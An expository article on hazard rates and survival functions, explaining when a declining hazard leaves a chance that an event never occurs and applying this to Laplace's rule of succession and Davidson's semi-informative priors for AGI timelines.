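# Decaying hazard rates and when they imply an event may never occur

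## Hazard rates and the test for whether an event must happen

A hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next short period, given that it has not happened yet. Statisticians use it to study deaths and breakdowns, but it applies to any event that can happen at most once, such as a first marriage, the proof of a conjecture, or the first landing of a person on Mars. Many hazard rates fall over time. If one keeps falling, even towards zero, the event may still be certain to happen eventually, or there may be a real chance that it never happens.

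The difference matters for forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson's report for the funder Open Philanthropy, defines AGI as software that equals the best humans at nearly every kind of mental work and costs no more to use than a person would. AI researchers have pursued this since the field began in 1956. If a forecaster lowers the yearly chance of AGI after each year of failure, how fast the estimate falls determines whether they must accept some chance that AGI never comes. There is an exact test for this.

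### From hazard to survival

Let T be the time from some starting date until the event happens, with T = ∞ if it never does. The survival function S(t) is the probability that the event has not happened by time t. It starts at 1 and never rises. The name comes from medicine, where the event is usually a death; for AGI, "survival" means that nobody has built it yet.

The hazard h(t) is the chance per unit of time that the event happens just after t, given that it has not happened by t. A hazard of 0.02 per year means a chance of about 0.02/12, or one in 600, over the next month. The cumulative hazard H(t) is the area under the hazard curve from the start to time t. Rodríguez describes it in *Survival Models*, a set of Princeton lecture notes, as the sum of the risks faced over that period.

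These quantities fit together in a few steps. Over a very short time dt, the probability of no event so far shrinks by the factor 1 − h(t)dt:

S(t + dt) = S(t) × (1 − h(t)dt)

So the slope of S at time t is −h(t)S(t). The slope of the natural logarithm of S is the slope of S divided by S, which is simply −h(t). Adding up these slopes from 0 to t gives ln S(t) − ln S(0) = −H(t), and since S(0) = 1, its logarithm is zero. Hence

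S(t) = exp(−H(t)),

where exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x.

Now let t grow without limit. The hazard is never negative, so H(t) never falls, and there are only two things it can do: level off at some finite total H(∞), or grow past every bound. The probability of never is the limit of S(t), which is exp(−H(∞)). If the total is finite, this is a positive number. If the total is infinite, it is zero. That is the whole test. (It assumes that H(t) is finite at every finite date; otherwise the event is certain to have happened by some particular date.)

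If the hazard is constant at 0.02 per year, it adds up to 1 after fifty years and 2 after a hundred. The chance that the event has not happened is therefore 37% at fifty years and 14% at a hundred, and it keeps falling toward zero. If the hazard instead starts at α per year and shrinks exponentially, h(t) = α·exp(−βt), it adds up to α/β over all time, and the probability that the event never happens is exp(−α/β). *The Bivariate Defective Gompertz Distribution Based on Clayton Copula* (2020) describes this model, which Cantor and Shuster introduced in 1992 for diseases that some patients survive for good. With α and β both at 0.05 per year, the hazard starts at 5% a year and falls by about a twentieth annually. Its total is 1, so the chance that the event never happens is 37%.

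The equation also runs backwards: the total hazard is minus the logarithm of the probability of never. *A competing risks interpretation of Hawkes processes* (2020) puts it this way for chains of events in which one event can set off others. In a stable chain the total is below 1, so the chance that a given trigger never produces its follow-up must exceed 1/e, or 37%. (The paper prints 63% as the lower bound, but that figure is the ceiling on the chance that the follow-up does happen.)

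Multiplying the hazard by the same positive number at every date does not change whether the event is certain to happen eventually, because it cannot turn a finite total into an infinite one. In the example, doubling the hazard at every date doubles the total and lowers the chance that the event never happens from 37% to 14%, but not to zero. Two forecasters who disagree tenfold about the yearly chance of AGI, at every date, must therefore agree on whether its arrival is certain. The hazard over the early years, or any other finite period, does not determine whether the event is certain either. It adds a finite amount to the total, so it can change the size of the chance that the event never happens, but whether there is such a chance depends only on the hazard over the endless remainder.

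### The same test for separate trials

Forecasters often work with separate attempts or calendar years instead of continuous time. The hazard h_k is then the chance that the event happens on trial k, given that it did not happen on any earlier trial. As *Survival prediction models*, an introduction to the discrete method, points out, this is a conditional probability and no longer a rate, so it lies between 0 and 1. The probability of no event in the first n trials is a product:

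S(n) = (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2) … (1 − h_n)

This formula does not require the trials to be independent. The chance of failing twice is the chance of failing the first time multiplied by the chance of failing the second time *given the first failure*, and the same rule extends to any number of trials. *Mechanisms and mediation in survival analysis* builds the discrete model on this chain of conditional probabilities. Each h_k already accounts for anything that links the trials, such as a shared obstacle or a lesson learned from the last attempt.

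Adding up unconditional chances instead of hazards can give the wrong answer. Suppose a fair coin is tossed once, and every attempt would work if it landed heads and none would if it landed tails. Viewed from the start, each attempt has a 1/2 chance of being one that would work. These chances add up to infinity, yet the probability of never succeeding is 1/2. The first hazard is 1/2, but all later ones are 0, because a first failure means the coin landed tails. The hazards therefore add up to only 1/2, and multiplying the chances of failure at each attempt gives (1/2) × 1 × 1 × … = 1/2, the correct probability of never succeeding.

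The claim to prove is that, if every h_k is below 1, the infinite product stays above zero exactly when the sum of the h_k is finite. (A single h_k equal to 1 would make the event certain whatever the sum.)

Suppose first that the sum is infinite. For any number x, 1 − x is at most exp(−x), because the straight line 1 − x touches the curve exp(−x) at x = 0 and lies below it everywhere else. Applying this to each factor,

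S(n) ≤ exp(−(h_1 + h_2 + … + h_n)).

The sum in the exponent grows without limit, so the right-hand side goes to zero and takes S(n) with it.

Suppose instead that the sum is finite. Then there is some trial N after which all the remaining hazards together add up to no more than 1/2. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. So, once the first N trials have failed, the chance of an event on any later trial is at most 1/2, and the chance of no event on any of them is at least 1/2. The probability of getting through the first N trials is a product of finitely many positive numbers, which is positive. The probability of never is therefore at least half of a positive number. ∎

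Two sequences illustrate the test. In the first, the chances are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. In the second, they are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which add up to infinity because 1/3 + 1/4 is more than 1/2, the next four terms together are more than 1/2, the next eight are too, and so on without end. The probability of surviving n trials in the second case is (1/2)(2/3)(3/4)…(n/(n + 1)), where each numerator cancels the denominator before it, leaving 1/(n + 1).

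| Trials so far, all failed | Latest chance, halving sequence | Probability of no event | Latest chance, second sequence | Probability of no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 50% | 1/2 | 50% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 37.5% | 1/3 | 33.3% |
| 5 | 1/32 | 29.8% | 1/6 | 16.7% |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 28.9% | 1/11 | 9.1% |
| 100 | about 10⁻³⁰ | 28.9% | 1/101 | 1.0% |
| Limit | 0 | 28.9% | 0 | 0 |

The halving product has no simple closed form, but the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences gives its value as 0.288788. Using the sum of the chances, 1, as the cumulative hazard gives exp(−1), or about 37%, instead. The results differ because a discrete chance of 1/2 adds −ln(1/2), or about 0.69, to the cumulative hazard rather than 0.5. The sum of the chances and the cumulative hazard are nearly equal when the chances are small, and they are always either both finite or both infinite.

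### How failure changes the chance of never

Suppose the event has not happened by time t. If it is never going to happen, then it has certainly not happened by t, so the rule for conditional probability gives

P(never, given no event by t) = P(never) / S(t).

The top of the fraction is fixed at P(never), and the bottom falls towards the same value. If P(never) is above zero, the ratio therefore climbs towards 1 as the failures accumulate. In the halving sequence, it starts at 29% and rises to 58% after one failure, 77% after two and 97% after five. If P(never) is zero, the ratio is zero divided by a positive number, so it stays at zero however long the wait.

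Cancer researchers use the same formula. In *On estimating the time to statistical cure*, Jakobsen, Andersson and colleagues (2020) derive the probability that a patient who has survived to time t is cured. It equals the proportion of patients cured at the outset divided by survival to t, measured relative to the general population. Some earlier studies declared patients cured once this probability passed 95%. But calculating it requires a good estimate of the proportion cured at the outset, and Jakobsen and colleagues warn that such estimates can be badly biased.

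Davidson's figures for AGI follow the pattern. He tries a 20% initial weight on AGI being impossible, with the other 80% on a rule under which it arrives eventually, and counts each calendar year from 1956 as a trial. If that rule gives the first year a chance of 1 in 300, the overall probability of no AGI by 2020 is about 86%, so the weight on "impossible" rises to 20% divided by 86%, or 23%. It would rise to 29% with a first-year chance of 1 in 100, and to 67% with 1 in 10, because failure is more surprising to someone who expected early success. Davidson also notes that all his other priors imply eventual AGI, provided the inputs to research grow without limit, so under those priors the probability that AGI never arrives remains zero after 64 years of failure.

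### Means, medians and missing percentiles

When an event has a positive probability of never happening, the probabilities of all the finite dates add up to less than 1. Statisticians call such a distribution defective, or improper. Vila, Nakano and Dorea (2026), in *Unified formulas for conditional quantities and transportation functionals*, show that it becomes an ordinary distribution if "infinity" is added as a possible date and given the missing probability. They also write it as a mixture in which the event never happens with probability p, and with probability 1 − p happens at a date drawn from a distribution whose probabilities over finite dates add up to 1. So a forecaster who gives the event a yearly chance that shrinks fast enough can hold the same view as one who sets aside p at the start.

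A defective distribution, which leaves some chance that the event never happens, has an infinite mean date, because even a 1% chance of an infinite wait makes the average infinite. But an infinite mean doesn't imply that the event might never happen. If the hazard rates on successive trials are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the event is certain to happen, but the average number of trials it takes is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is also infinite.

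Some percentiles remain finite even when an event may never happen. If the chance that it never happens is 23%, the probability that it has happened can approach 77% but cannot exceed it. The median date therefore still exists, but there is no date by which the event will have happened with probability 80%. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, a paper on why things that have lasted long tend to last longer, remarks in a footnote that both the mean and the median become infinite once an object has some chance of lasting forever. For the median, that is true only if the chance is at least one half.

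The probability that an event never happens can rise above 50% simply because time passes without it. With the earlier example of a hazard that starts at 5% a year and shrinks by about a twentieth annually, the median date is initially 24 years away. As years pass without the event, the median moves later at an increasing rate. Counted from the start, it is at about year 27 after one year and about year 49 after five. After a little over seven years, the probability that the event never happens passes 50%, and there is no longer a median date.

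A second median is easily confused with the first. Rodríguez illustrates the difference with the age by which half the population has married and the age by which half of those who will ever marry have done so. The second age is earlier. In the 5% example, the first median is 24 years and the second is just under 10. The same person can therefore give very different answers to "When do you expect AGI?" and "If AGI is ever built, when do you expect it?"

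The same distinction explains why textbooks disagree about whether a hazard function must integrate to infinity. This requirement is the assumption that the event must happen, restated in terms of the hazard h. Rodríguez says this explicitly and adds that the hazard and survival functions remain well defined without it. *Probability Models in Survival Analysis*, a textbook chapter, states that all hazard functions must integrate to infinity and all survivor functions must fall to zero. Ord likewise calls unbounded cumulative hazard part of the standard definition. Under that definition, a function with a finite integral is not a hazard function, so events that may never happen are excluded.

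The hazard does have to add up to infinity if it is calculated only among cases in which the event eventually happens. This conditional hazard is the density of events at t divided by S(t) − S(∞) instead of by S(t), which excludes cases in which the event never happens. It is always higher than the ordinary hazard if there is some chance of such an outcome. In the 5% example, the ordinary hazard falls toward zero, while the conditional hazard starts at 7.9% a year and levels off at 5%. Rodríguez observes that only the ordinary hazard can be estimated from a record in which the event has not yet happened, because nobody can tell which of the waiting cases will wait forever. A yearly chance of AGI, given no AGI so far, is an ordinary hazard, and its definition doesn't require it to add up to infinity.

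## How fast a hazard must fall to leave a chance of never

If a hazard stays above some fixed level, however low, the event is certain to happen eventually, because every year adds at least that much to the total hazard. So an event has a chance of never happening only if its hazard falls towards zero, apart from spikes that become ever rarer or briefer. The hazard must also fall fast enough, which the sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 did not. The dividing line is very close to a hazard that falls in inverse proportion to time.

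### The boundary near 1/t

Suppose that from some date t₀ onwards the hazard is at least c/t, where c is any positive number. (Learning from repeated failure typically produces a hazard of this kind.) The area under c/t from t₀ to a later date T is c × ln(T/t₀), which grows slowly but passes every bound. Therefore

S(T) ≤ S(t₀) × (t₀/T)^c,

and the right-hand side goes to zero as T grows. The event is certain.

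Now suppose that from t₀ onwards the hazard is at most C/t^p, with p greater than 1. The area under this curve, all the way to infinity, is

∫ C/t^p dt = C / ((p − 1) × t₀^(p − 1)).

This is finite, so the probability of never is at least S(t₀) multiplied by exp of minus this number, which is positive.

The difference can be explained by dividing the future into stretches that double in length, such as years 100 to 200, 200 to 400, and 400 to 800. Under c/t, each stretch lasts twice as long as the one before at half the hazard, so every stretch adds the same amount to the cumulative hazard and the total is infinite. Under C/t², each stretch adds half as much as the one before, so the total is finite. The amounts also shrink by a constant factor for any other p above 1, though the factor is close to 1 when p is just above 1.

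The same boundary holds for yearly trials whose chances never rise from one year to the next, because the sum of the chances then differs from the matching integral by at most the first term. A hazard that jumps up and down may satisfy neither condition, and then you have to add it up directly. For example, an event that can happen only in years 100, 200, 400, 800 and so on, with a 1% chance each time, has zero hazard in almost every year but is certain to happen eventually.

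Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply this test to the survival of civilisation. In their model, exponentially growing technology makes the world more dangerous but also makes people richer, and a planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety. The result depends on a parameter γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is below 1, the yearly chance of catastrophe settles at a positive level. If γ equals 1, it falls in proportion to 1/t. If γ is above 1, it eventually falls exponentially. Catastrophe is therefore certain unless γ is above 1, even though the hazard also falls to zero when γ equals 1.

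Whether the hazard falls fast enough also depends on how fast technology grows. With the paper's illustrative values, which include γ = 1.5, the hazard eventually falls as the inverse fifth root of the level of technology. If technology grew only as a power of time, t^k, the hazard would fall as 1/t^(k/5), and civilisation could last forever only if k were above 5.

Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, suppose that each copy of something has a chance µ of failing in any period, independently of the others, and that surviving copies quickly replace lost ones. The chance that all N copies fail in the same period is then µ^N. If N stays constant, total loss is certain. If N grows as the logarithm of time to base a, the hazard falls as a power of time, and the power exceeds 1 when a is below 1/µ. With µ = 1/10, base 10 gives a hazard of exactly 1/t, so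 total loss is still certain. Base 5 gives about 1/t^1.43, which leaves a chance of lasting forever. After a million periods, N is six with base 10 and eight or nine with base 5.

Sandberg and Armstrong show that if the risk to a single copy already falls as 1/t, adding one more copy is enough to leave a chance of never losing both, because the chance of losing both in the same period falls as 1/t². Reducing the single-copy risk by a constant factor, however large, would not be enough. The argument assumes that the copies fail independently. In practice, Sandberg and Armstrong expect risks that hit all copies at once to dominate, and if such a shared risk never falls towards zero, no number of copies will help.

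### Closer to the boundary

Some hazards fall faster than 1/t but more slowly than 1/t^p for any p above 1. Logarithms supply the standard examples. Substituting u = ln t, so that du = dt/t, gives

∫ dt/(t ln t) = ∫ du/u = ln u = ln(ln t),

which grows without limit, and, starting from t₀,

∫ dt/(t (ln t)²) = ∫ du/u² = 1/ln t₀,

which is finite. So a hazard of 1/(t ln t) makes the event certain, and a hazard of 1/(t (ln t)²) does not. The first integral is infinite only in a very patient sense: ln(ln t) is about 3 when t is a billion and about 5.4 when t is 10¹⁰⁰.

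No hazard curve marks the exact boundary between certainty and a chance of never, even if one repeats the trick with ln(ln t) and so on. If a hazard h has a cumulative hazard H that grows to infinity, then h/H is smaller than h by an ever larger factor, yet its cumulative hazard grows as ln H, which is still infinite in the limit. For example, this turns 1/t into 1/(t ln t). Similarly, if the total hazard is finite, then h/√R, where R(t) is the cumulative hazard remaining after t, is larger than h by an ever larger factor, but its total from t₀ onwards is 2√R(t₀), which is finite.

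Uncertainty about the size of a hazard can also produce hazards near the boundary. In the paper on the Lindy effect, Ord considers hazards of the form k × t^β, where k is unknown and equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and some maximum K. For β above −1, the probability of survival eventually falls as a power of time. For β below −1, the hazard falls faster than 1/t. The standard definition Ord follows rules such hazards out, but Ord adds in a footnote that one could extend the model to include them. The object would then have a nonzero chance of lasting forever, and that chance would grow with its age.

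This leaves β = −1, where the hazard is k/t. For every positive k the event is certain. Averaging the survival curves over the possible values of k, starting from t = 1, gives

S(t) = (1 − t^(−K)) / (K ln t).

This survival probability still goes to zero, but only about as fast as 1/ln t, and the corresponding hazard approaches 1/(t ln t). A forecaster who is sure that the hazard is inversely proportional to time, but has no idea of its size, is therefore closer to the boundary beyond which the event may never occur, but still assigns probability 1 to it occurring eventually.

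### Eight declines from the same starting point

To see how much the rate of decline matters in practice, suppose that an event has not happened by year 70 and that its hazard is then 3% a year. If the count starts in 1956, year 70 is 2026. The 3% is only for illustration. Scaling each curve to pass through 3% at year 70 gives the following totals from then on:

- If the hazard halves every L years, the total is 0.03 × ∫ 2^(−s/L) ds = 0.03 × L/ln 2, where s counts years after year 70.
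- If it falls as 1/t^p with p above 1, the total is 0.03 × ∫ (70/t)^p dt = 0.03 × 70/(p − 1), or 2.1/(p − 1).
- If it falls as 1/t, the total up to year T is 2.1 × ln(T/70), which has no limit.
- If it falls as 1/(t ln t), the total up to year T is 2.1 × ln 70 × ln(ln T/ln 70), which has no limit either.
- If it falls as 1/(t (ln t)²), the total is 2.1 × (ln 70)² × (1/ln 70), or 2.1 × ln 70.

The probability of never is exp of minus the total.

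| Hazard after year 70 | Total hazard to come | No event in next 100 years | No event in next 1,000 years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every 10 years | 0.43 | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Halves every 50 years | 2.16 | 20% | 11% | 11% |
| Falls as 1/t² | 2.1 | 29% | 14% | 12% |
| Falls as 1/t^1.5 | 4.2 | 22% | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| Falls as 1/(t (ln t)²) | 8.9 | 21% | 3.1% | 0.013% |
| Falls as 1/t^1.1 | 21 | 17% | 0.67% | under one in a billion |
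| Falls as 1/(t ln t) | infinite | 18% | 1.2% | 0 |
| Falls as 1/t | infinite | 16% | 0.33% | 0 |

When the hazard falls only slightly faster than 1/t, the chance that the event never happens is positive but can be negligible. A hazard that falls as 1/t^1.1 leaves such a chance and one that falls as 1/t does not, yet their median waits are 28 and 27 years, and no bet that could be settled within a forecaster's lifetime would separate them by much. The chance of never is more than a hundred million times larger under 1/t² than under 1/t^1.1. For most purposes, the size of the total hazard matters more than whether it is finite.

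Dividing the total hazard by the present 3% a year expresses it as years of risk at the present rate. If the hazard halves every ten years, the total over all future time equals about 14 years at that rate. If it falls as 1/t^1.1, the total equals 700 years. An exponential decline can also leave only a tiny chance of never if it is slow enough. With a half-life of 485 years, the total hazard is 21, the same as under 1/t^1.1. *A new approach for Bayesian joint modeling of longitudinal and cure-survival outcomes* (2025) writes the exponential model with a parameter α for the hazard's rate of growth. Any negative α leaves a positive chance of never, but that chance shrinks smoothly to zero as α approaches zero from below.

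A hazard that eventually falls faster does not always leave a larger chance of never. The hazard 1/t^1.1 eventually falls faster than 1/(t (ln t)²), but the table shows that it leaves a far smaller chance of never. The squared-logarithm hazard falls faster at first and stays lower until about year 10²⁴. Its cumulative hazard also builds up very slowly, reaching half its total by year 4,900, three-quarters by year 24 million, and nine-tenths by about year 3 × 10¹⁸, which is hundreds of millions of times the universe's present age. At year 24 million, the probability of no event is still 0.12%, about nine times the probability of never.

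No forecast is trustworthy over such periods. Ord similarly warns that calculations using distributions with infinite means can depend on durations far beyond any data, and that some effect missing from the model may cut off the extreme cases. The chance of never has the same problem. *Competing-Risk Cure Models* (2026), a review of statistical models in which some patients never suffer the event, notes that defective models derive the cured fraction solely from the far end of the survival curve. In *Defective Models for Cure Rate Modeling*, Rocha (2016) considers it an advantage that such models need not assume in advance that anyone is immune. The drawback is that a formula fitted to the observed years also determines the answer for all later years.

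In some cases the data cover most of the period that matters. Rocha describes records of 3,371 American marriages, the longest observed for 73 years. The estimated share of couples who had not divorced levels off at about 56%, with almost no divorces in the second half of the period. That corresponds to a total hazard of about 0.59. The divorce hazard beyond a human lifetime doesn't matter because people die, but the arrival of a technology has no such natural cutoff.

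A small constant hazard can eliminate the chance that an event never occurs while barely changing practical forecasts. For example, if a hazard that halves every ten years leaves a 65% chance of never, adding a second cause with a constant hazard of 1 in 100,000 a year reduces that chance to zero. Yet the probability of no event in the next 1,000 years only drops from 65% to 64%. When several causes could each bring about an event, their hazards add and their probabilities of never multiply, as *Competing-Risk Cure Models* describes for defective models. An event therefore has a chance of never occurring only if the hazard from every cause has a finite total over all time.

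### An infinite expected wait can still end

If an event's chances of happening in successive periods are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the event is certain to happen eventually, but the average wait is infinite. The simplest counterpart in continuous time is an event that has not happened by year t₀ and has probability t₀/t of still not having happened by a later year t. This probability falls to zero as t increases, but the expected further wait is infinite, because the area under the survival curve from t₀ to year T is t₀ × ln(T/t₀), which grows without limit as T increases.

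When the hazard falls exactly in proportion to 1/t, it can be written as c/t, and the survival curve is (t₀/t)^c. The event is certain for any positive c, but the expected further wait, which is the area under the curve, is finite only when c is above 1. It then equals t₀/(c − 1). The 1/t row of the table has c = 0.03 × 70 = 2.1, which gives an expected wait of about 64 years. If the hazard at year 70 were 1% instead of 3%, c would be 0.7 and the expected wait would be infinite, although the event would still be certain. In the 1/(t ln t) row, the expected wait is infinite whatever the starting hazard. *Evaluating the Infinite* (Ord, 2025) makes the same point about humanity's future: even someone certain that it will end may have to assign it an infinite expected length if the hazard declines.

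A random walk can make failure certain or leave a chance that it never happens, depending on whether the walk drifts. Ord's paper on the Lindy effect describes a model suggested by Nassim Taleb, in which an object's robustness wanders up and down at random and the object fails when its robustness hits a floor. If the walk is equally likely to go either way, the probability of survival eventually falls as 1/√t. The hazard is then about 1/(2t), so failure is certain, though the expected wait is infinite. Rocha gives a formula for a walk that also drifts away from the floor. If it starts one unit above the floor, drifts upward at rate d and has variance b per unit of time, the probability that it never hits the floor is 1 − exp(−2d/b). With d = 1 and b = 5, that is 33%. With d = 0.01 and b = 1, it is only 2%. The expected wait is infinite in both of these cases too.

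An outcome with probability zero can still be logically possible. An event with chances 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on could fail to happen on every trial, just as a coin could land heads forever. Ord suggests giving such outcomes infinitesimal probabilities, which are above zero but smaller than any positive real number. The method evaluates the survival function at an infinite time ω instead of taking its limit. With one trial per unit of time, the probability that the event never happens is then about 1/ω. The probability that a coin lands heads on every toss is about 2^(−ω), which is infinitely smaller. Ord offers this only as the beginning of a theory, and the values depend on the choice of starting moment and unit of time. The theory would allow comparisons among events that standard probability treats as equally certain, but the total hazard would still have to be finite to leave a positive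 real probability of never.

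## The rule of succession: failure lowers the chance, but arrival stays certain

The chances 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which make an event certain even though they shrink towards zero, come from the rule of succession. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed it for a problem about sunrises. If you know only that the sun has risen on each of the last n days, Laplace put the chance that it rises tomorrow at (n + 1)/(n + 2), and the chance that it does not at 1/(n + 2). By the same reasoning, if people have tried and failed to build a technology for n years, the chance that they succeed next year is 1/(n + 2).

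A simpler rule would set the hazard to the share of past attempts that succeeded. After n years without a success, even if n is 1, that share is zero, and a forecaster using the rule would conclude that the event will never happen. As Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains, this gives no chance to a technology that nobody has invented yet.

### Learning from failure

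Suppose each year of serious research has the same chance p of producing AGI, but nobody knows what p is. Failure is more likely when p is small, so each failure is evidence for smaller values of p. The forecaster's probability that AGI arrives next year therefore falls, although p itself doesn't change.

Davidson illustrates this with a red button. A coin toss has settled whether each press has an 80% or a 1% chance of making a popping sound. The chance that the first press makes a sound is the average of the two, 40.5%. If the button stays silent, the 1% setting becomes much more likely, and the chance for the second press drops to about 14%, even though the button itself hasn't changed.

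This is a natural model of a search in which nobody can tell how close the answer is. In the comments on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, the LessWrong version of the same explainer, one reader defends the model with Thomas Edison's search for a light-bulb filament. Edison tried thousands of plant materials, each with about the same chance of working as the one before. He would have succeeded at once if he had started with carbonised cotton thread. The same reader mentions the "equal-odds rule" from studies of science, which holds that each paper or patent has a similar chance of success.

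The model also gives sensible answers after very long periods of failure. A forecaster might reasonably start with a yearly chance of 1/300, but Davidson argues that keeping it there after 10,000 years of failed effort would be unreasonable. And the forecaster doesn't have to judge how much work remains, which is useful if such judgements are unreliable.

### Deriving the rule

Laplace's starting assumption was that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior, a prior being what someone believes before seeing the evidence. For a known p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Averaging this over all values of p gives the survival function:

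S(n) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1)

The hazard on the next trial is the proportion by which survival then falls:

1 − S(n + 1)/S(n) = 1 − (n + 1)/(n + 2) = 1/(n + 2)

Since S(n) goes to zero, the event is certain to happen eventually. This is because any fixed p above zero, however small, makes success certain in the long run. Failure could go on forever only if p were exactly zero, and a uniform prior gives probability zero to any single value, including zero.

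The same holds for every prior over a fixed p, whatever its shape. Choose any small number ε. Either p is below ε, or the chance of n failures is at most (1 − ε)^n. Therefore

S(n) ≤ P(p < ε) + (1 − ε)^n.

As n grows, the last term goes to zero, so the probability that the event never occurs is at most P(p < ε). This holds for every ε > 0, and P(p < ε) shrinks to P(p = 0) as ε shrinks to zero. The probability that the event never occurs is also at least P(p = 0), because p = 0 guarantees failure, so the two are equal. ∎ Someone who believes in a fixed but unknown chance can therefore allow for "never" only by giving p = 0 a positive prior probability.

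### Adding virtual successes and failures

Laplace's rule gives the same answers as pretending to have seen one success and one failure before the first trial. After n real failures, there is then one success among n + 2 observations. The usual generalisation is to start with a virtual successes and b virtual failures, where a and b can be any positive numbers, including fractions. This corresponds to a beta prior, whose density at p is proportional to

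p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1).

Its average is a/(a + b). Each failure multiplies the density by 1 − p, which adds 1 to b and leaves a alone. After n failures the hazard is therefore

a/(a + b + n).

Multiplying the chances of failure on successive trials gives

S(n) = b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + n − 1)/(a + b + n − 1).

For large n, the chance of no success in n trials is close to a constant times n^(−a). When a = 1, multiplying a large n by ten cuts that chance to about a tenth, while the same reduction takes a hundred times as many trials when a = 1/2.

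For any a above zero and any b, the hazards add up to infinity because they eventually fall in proportion to 1/n. The probability that success never comes is therefore zero, however pessimistic the prior is. If a = 1 and the first trial has a one-in-a-trillion chance of success, it takes almost a trillion trials to reach an even chance of success, but success is still certain.

### Davidson's forecast for AGI

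In his March 2021 report, Davidson first applies Laplace's rule directly, with each calendar year from 1957 to 2020 as a failed trial. After these 64 failures, the rule gives AGI a 1/66 chance of arriving in 2021 and a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2036. But it also implies that researchers in 1956 should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years, since S(10) is 1/11. Davidson rejects this because ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly. He adds that a forecast that starts too high will still be too high after 64 failures.

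The length of a trial also affects the result more than it should. With monthly instead of yearly trials, Laplace's rule gives a 99% chance of AGI in the first ten years. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for someone who claims to know nothing, has half a virtual success and half a virtual failure. With yearly trials, it gives an 82% chance over the same ten years, which Davidson also considers far too high.

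His alternative, which he calls a semi-informative prior, has four inputs:

- The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first trial, which he writes as 1/N.
- The number of virtual successes, v, sets how slowly failures lower that chance.
- The start time determines which past failures count.
- The trial definition says what counts as one attempt. It can be a calendar year, or a given growth in research effort or computing power.

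After n failures, the hazard is

1/(N + n/v).

This is the beta formula in different notation, with v = a and N = (a + b)/a. Laplace's rule has N = 2 and v = 1.

To choose N, Davidson compares AGI with other achievements. He lists 11 ambitious goals that fields of science and engineering have reached, with a median time of 75 years. From these he derives a conservative estimate of 1/300, which means a 25% chance of success within a century, and an optimistic one of 1/50. Counting two past technological changes as comparable in impact, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, suggests a ceiling of about 1/130. Notable mathematical conjectures have had a chance of about 1/170 of being solved in any given year, though he thinks they resemble AGI least. Overall, Davidson favours first-trial probabilities between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate, and describes all of these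 arguments as fairly weak. (Epoch AI's explainer gives his first-trial probability as 4%, which is actually his chance of AGI by 2036.)

With one virtual success, the product for S(n) simplifies to (N − 1)/(N − 1 + n). After n failures, the chance of success within the next m trials is m/(N − 1 + n + m). The table shows his forecasts from 2021 and the same forecasts recomputed with 70 failures, one for each year from 1957 to 2026.

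| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, after 64 failures | Chance in the next year, after 70 failures | AGI by 2036, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 1/72 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 1/170 | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 1/370 | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1/1070 | 0.9% |

These numbers depend on how long people have tried to build AGI without success. They leave out nearly everything else people know about AI, including how capable the systems have become. Davidson calls this a key limitation in *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a summary of the full report, and he intended the results as a starting point for forecasters to adjust. His overall estimate for 2036 was 8%, because he also measured the attempt by researchers and computing power, and gave some weight to AGI being impossible.

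The table shows that seventy years of failure matter little to someone who expected a long wait. The rule lowers Laplace's yearly chance from 1/2 to 1/72, but a forecaster who began at 1/300 only moves to 1/370. With one virtual success, that forecaster now has the same beliefs as someone who starts today at 1/370 and has seen no failures. The 70 failures do keep the yearly chance from exceeding 1/71, whatever the first-trial probability. But Davidson finds that they can't by themselves justify a chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5%, which requires some other reason, such as a very low first-trial probability.

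Starting the count earlier adds failures. If it begins in 5000 BC and every year counts equally, the 4.2% in the table drops to 0.22%. Davidson considers this misleading because technology advanced much more slowly in ancient times. When he weights years by technological progress, the seven millennia before 1956 count as only 139 trials, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 3.1%. Neither the start date nor the weighting affects whether AGI is certain to arrive.

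### How slowly certainty can arrive

The number of virtual successes has little effect on forecasts for the next few decades, but a large effect on forecasts for the distant future. To choose it, Davidson considers a forecaster who starts with a yearly chance of 1/100 and then sees 50 failures. The chance falls to 1/600 with 0.1 virtual successes, to 1/150 with one, and to 1/105 with ten. He finds the first change much too large and the last much too small, and prefers values between 0.5 and 1. He credits two reviewers, Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, with the point that the forecaster should be more confident about p and use more virtual successes if the comparison cases are all about equally difficult and closely resemble AGI.

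The next table keeps the first-trial probability at 1/300 and counts from the first trial.

| Virtual successes | Chance in the next year, after 70 failures | No success in 1,000 years | Years until the chance of no success falls to 1% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/1000 | 70% | 3 × 10²¹ | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1/440 | 36% | 1.5 million | 0 |
| 1 | 1/370 | 23% | 30,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/335 | 14% | 5,400 | 0 |

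(For one virtual success, the long-run chances in Davidson's own table are ten times too low from 150,000 years onwards. The chance of no AGI by then is 0.2%, not 0.02%.) The expected wait is infinite in the first three rows. It is finite only with more than one virtual success, as in the last row, where it is 599 years.

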